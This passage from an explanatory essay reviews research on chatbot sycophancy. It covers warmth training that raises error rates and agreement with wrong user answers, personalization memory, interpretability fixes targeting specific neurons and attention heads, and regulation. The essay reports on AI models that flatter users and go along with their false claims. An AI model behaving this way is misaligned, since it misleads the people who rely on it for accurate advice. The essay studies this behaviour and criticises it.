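Cheng and colleagues compared an AI label with a human one. They didn't test an AI label against no label, so their study doesn't show whether adding one would reduce the effect. Still, most people who open ChatGPT already know they are talking to an AI, so a label would tell them nothing new.

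Making a chatbot seem less objective may not protect its users. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by sycophancy, but in the earlier experiment with 2,800 people, warnings changed how people saw the chatbot without reducing its influence. Perhaps people who already liked the advice were more inclined to call it objective, in which case the influence would have caused the perception.

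### What happens when developers train for warmth

Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of a reply while keeping its verdict the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training a model to sound warmer can change the verdict too (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*).

They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then trained GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warmer models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions, the user also expressed an emotion or suggested a wrong answer.

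| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warmer models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong answer | 11.0 |
| The question, an emotion and a wrong answer | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks, so an extra 7.4 points is a considerable increase. The abstract puts the increase at 10 to 30 points. The upper end is far above these five averages, so it probably comes from particular models and conditions.

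The warmer models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher when the user suggested no answer and 11.0 points higher when the user suggested a wrong one. The 3.6-point difference, about a third of the larger increase, therefore comes from sycophancy, a greater tendency to go along with the user. The rest is a general loss of accuracy.

Retraining alone does not seem to cause the loss of accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, also tended to increase errors, but the increases were smaller and less consistent. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly did not detect the problem. Only the smallest model scored noticeably worse, and only on one test.

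These models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training. The study also involved no users, so it doesn't show whether people believed the wrong answers. It does show that a company can accidentally make its chatbot more sycophantic by trying to make it friendlier, so companies can't assume they can remove the harmful agreement without losing the warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, such as skilled therapists, but did not test this.

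### Instructions, settings and phrasing

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that Cheng's team made a model more critical by telling it to begin its reply with "wait a minute." A language model generates each word partly based on the words before it, and in ordinary writing an objection usually follows that phrase.

The phrase would be easy to add, but the article gives no figures and describes no test of whether people's judgments improved. The phrase might also prompt objections to sound plans.

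Users can change their own wording. The UK AI Security Institute found that sycophancy depended on the type of input, the perspective from which the user wrote it, and how certain the user claimed to be. Ana could leave out her opinion and ask what the research shows about background checks. The chatbot would then have less to agree with, unless it had saved her opinion from an earlier conversation.

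Many chatbots do remember such things. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research from MIT and Penn State University in which memory and user profiles often made models more agreeable over long conversations. Turning these features off might help, but Ana would have to explain her circumstances in each new conversation. She would also have to suspect a problem first, and people are not good at noticing bias in their favor.

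### Changing the model's internal workings

Other researchers try to find the parts of a model that produce sycophancy and change only those. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) retrained the 3% of neurons (small computing units) that best predicted sycophantic behavior. Retraining so little of the model requires less data and should reduce side effects on its other abilities.

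In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, that carried the user's stated opinion to the point where the model chose its answer. Disabling these heads greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. But when a user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer, so a fix for one form of sycophancy may miss another.

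*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that a useful chatbot has to take account of what users tell it. It should change its advice, for example, when someone mentions a penicillin allergy. The paper suggests that factual sycophancy is partly this same process gone wrong, with the model giving a user's unsupported claim too much weight. When a user's belief conflicted with a claim from a seemingly reliable source in the same prompt, models sided with the source more often than with the user, which is hard to explain if sycophancy is only a tendency to please the user.

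The researchers found and removed a tiny set of weights (numbers a model learns during training) that supported sycophancy in openly available models. They warn that such fixes could make models less responsive to context in general. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise argues that methods against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to revise its answers for good reasons.

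Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and users object to every answer. If the model never changes an answer, it will finish with 80 correct, however good the objections are. It can do better only by accepting some of the objections to its 20 wrong answers, so a test that penalizes every change would reward the model for keeping its wrong answers. None of these papers shows whether the repaired models would leave people with more accurate beliefs.

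### When validation helps

Validation can be useful to someone in distress. One of the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues collected was about a person going through a divorce who had found ChatGPT helpful as a therapist even though it never challenged her. A self-described mental health professional defended the chatbot's affirming approach, and other users connected it to established principles of psychotherapy. Critics replied that constant validation can isolate people by making them feel justified in cutting off friends and relatives. These are anecdotes, but the benefits and harms they describe could both be real, even for the same person.

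Rehani and colleagues found that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic tended to rate it as more empathic. They suggest that the warmth people want from AI may be part of what makes it sycophantic. If so, removing every sign of sycophancy from a chatbot could also remove much of what comforts people.

A chatbot can support someone and acknowledge their feelings without agreeing that they were right. If Ana describes a fight with her sister, it can tell her that being left out of a family dinner must have hurt, and then ask what her sister might have been worried about. Encouragement can also help someone who underrates their work judge it more accurately, as long as the praise depends on the quality of the work.

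A chatbot that always contradicts people has the same fault as one that always agrees. If it would object to Ana's view whatever the evidence, she can't learn from its objection whether she is wrong. In the number-rule task, people who saw only examples that contradicted their guesses were about half as likely to find the rule as those who saw random examples. Users are also often right, and a chatbot that disputed their correct beliefs would make them less accurate.

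### What companies say and what regulators could check

Developers have openly aimed for warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues quote February 2025 guidelines in which OpenAI called for models to be "empathetic" and "engaging," and a 2024 article in which Anthropic described a "warm relationship" with users. Neither company asked for flattery, but the *Nature* study suggests that training toward such goals can produce it.

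According to The Decoder, Anthropic also concluded from its study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude that reducing sycophancy is not enough, because the risk came from how the user and the chatbot interacted. Some users treated the chatbot as an authority or became emotionally dependent on it, which a less flattering model would not necessarily prevent.

Cheng and colleagues want developers to audit models' behavior before release and to train for long-term effects as well as immediate satisfaction. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior researcher, told Stanford that sycophancy is a safety issue that "needs regulation and oversight." Requiring audits would address the commercial problem, since a company would have less to fear from a more flattering rival if both had to meet the same standard.

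Writing that standard would be difficult. Gemini ranked as both the most and least sycophantic model on different tests, so a company could pass by choosing a favorable test. A good score also might not benefit users. Naveed and Fain's four versions differed greatly on tests of sycophancy, yet people changed their opinions about equally often with each. To protect people's judgment, regulators would therefore need experiments on people as well as tests of the models.
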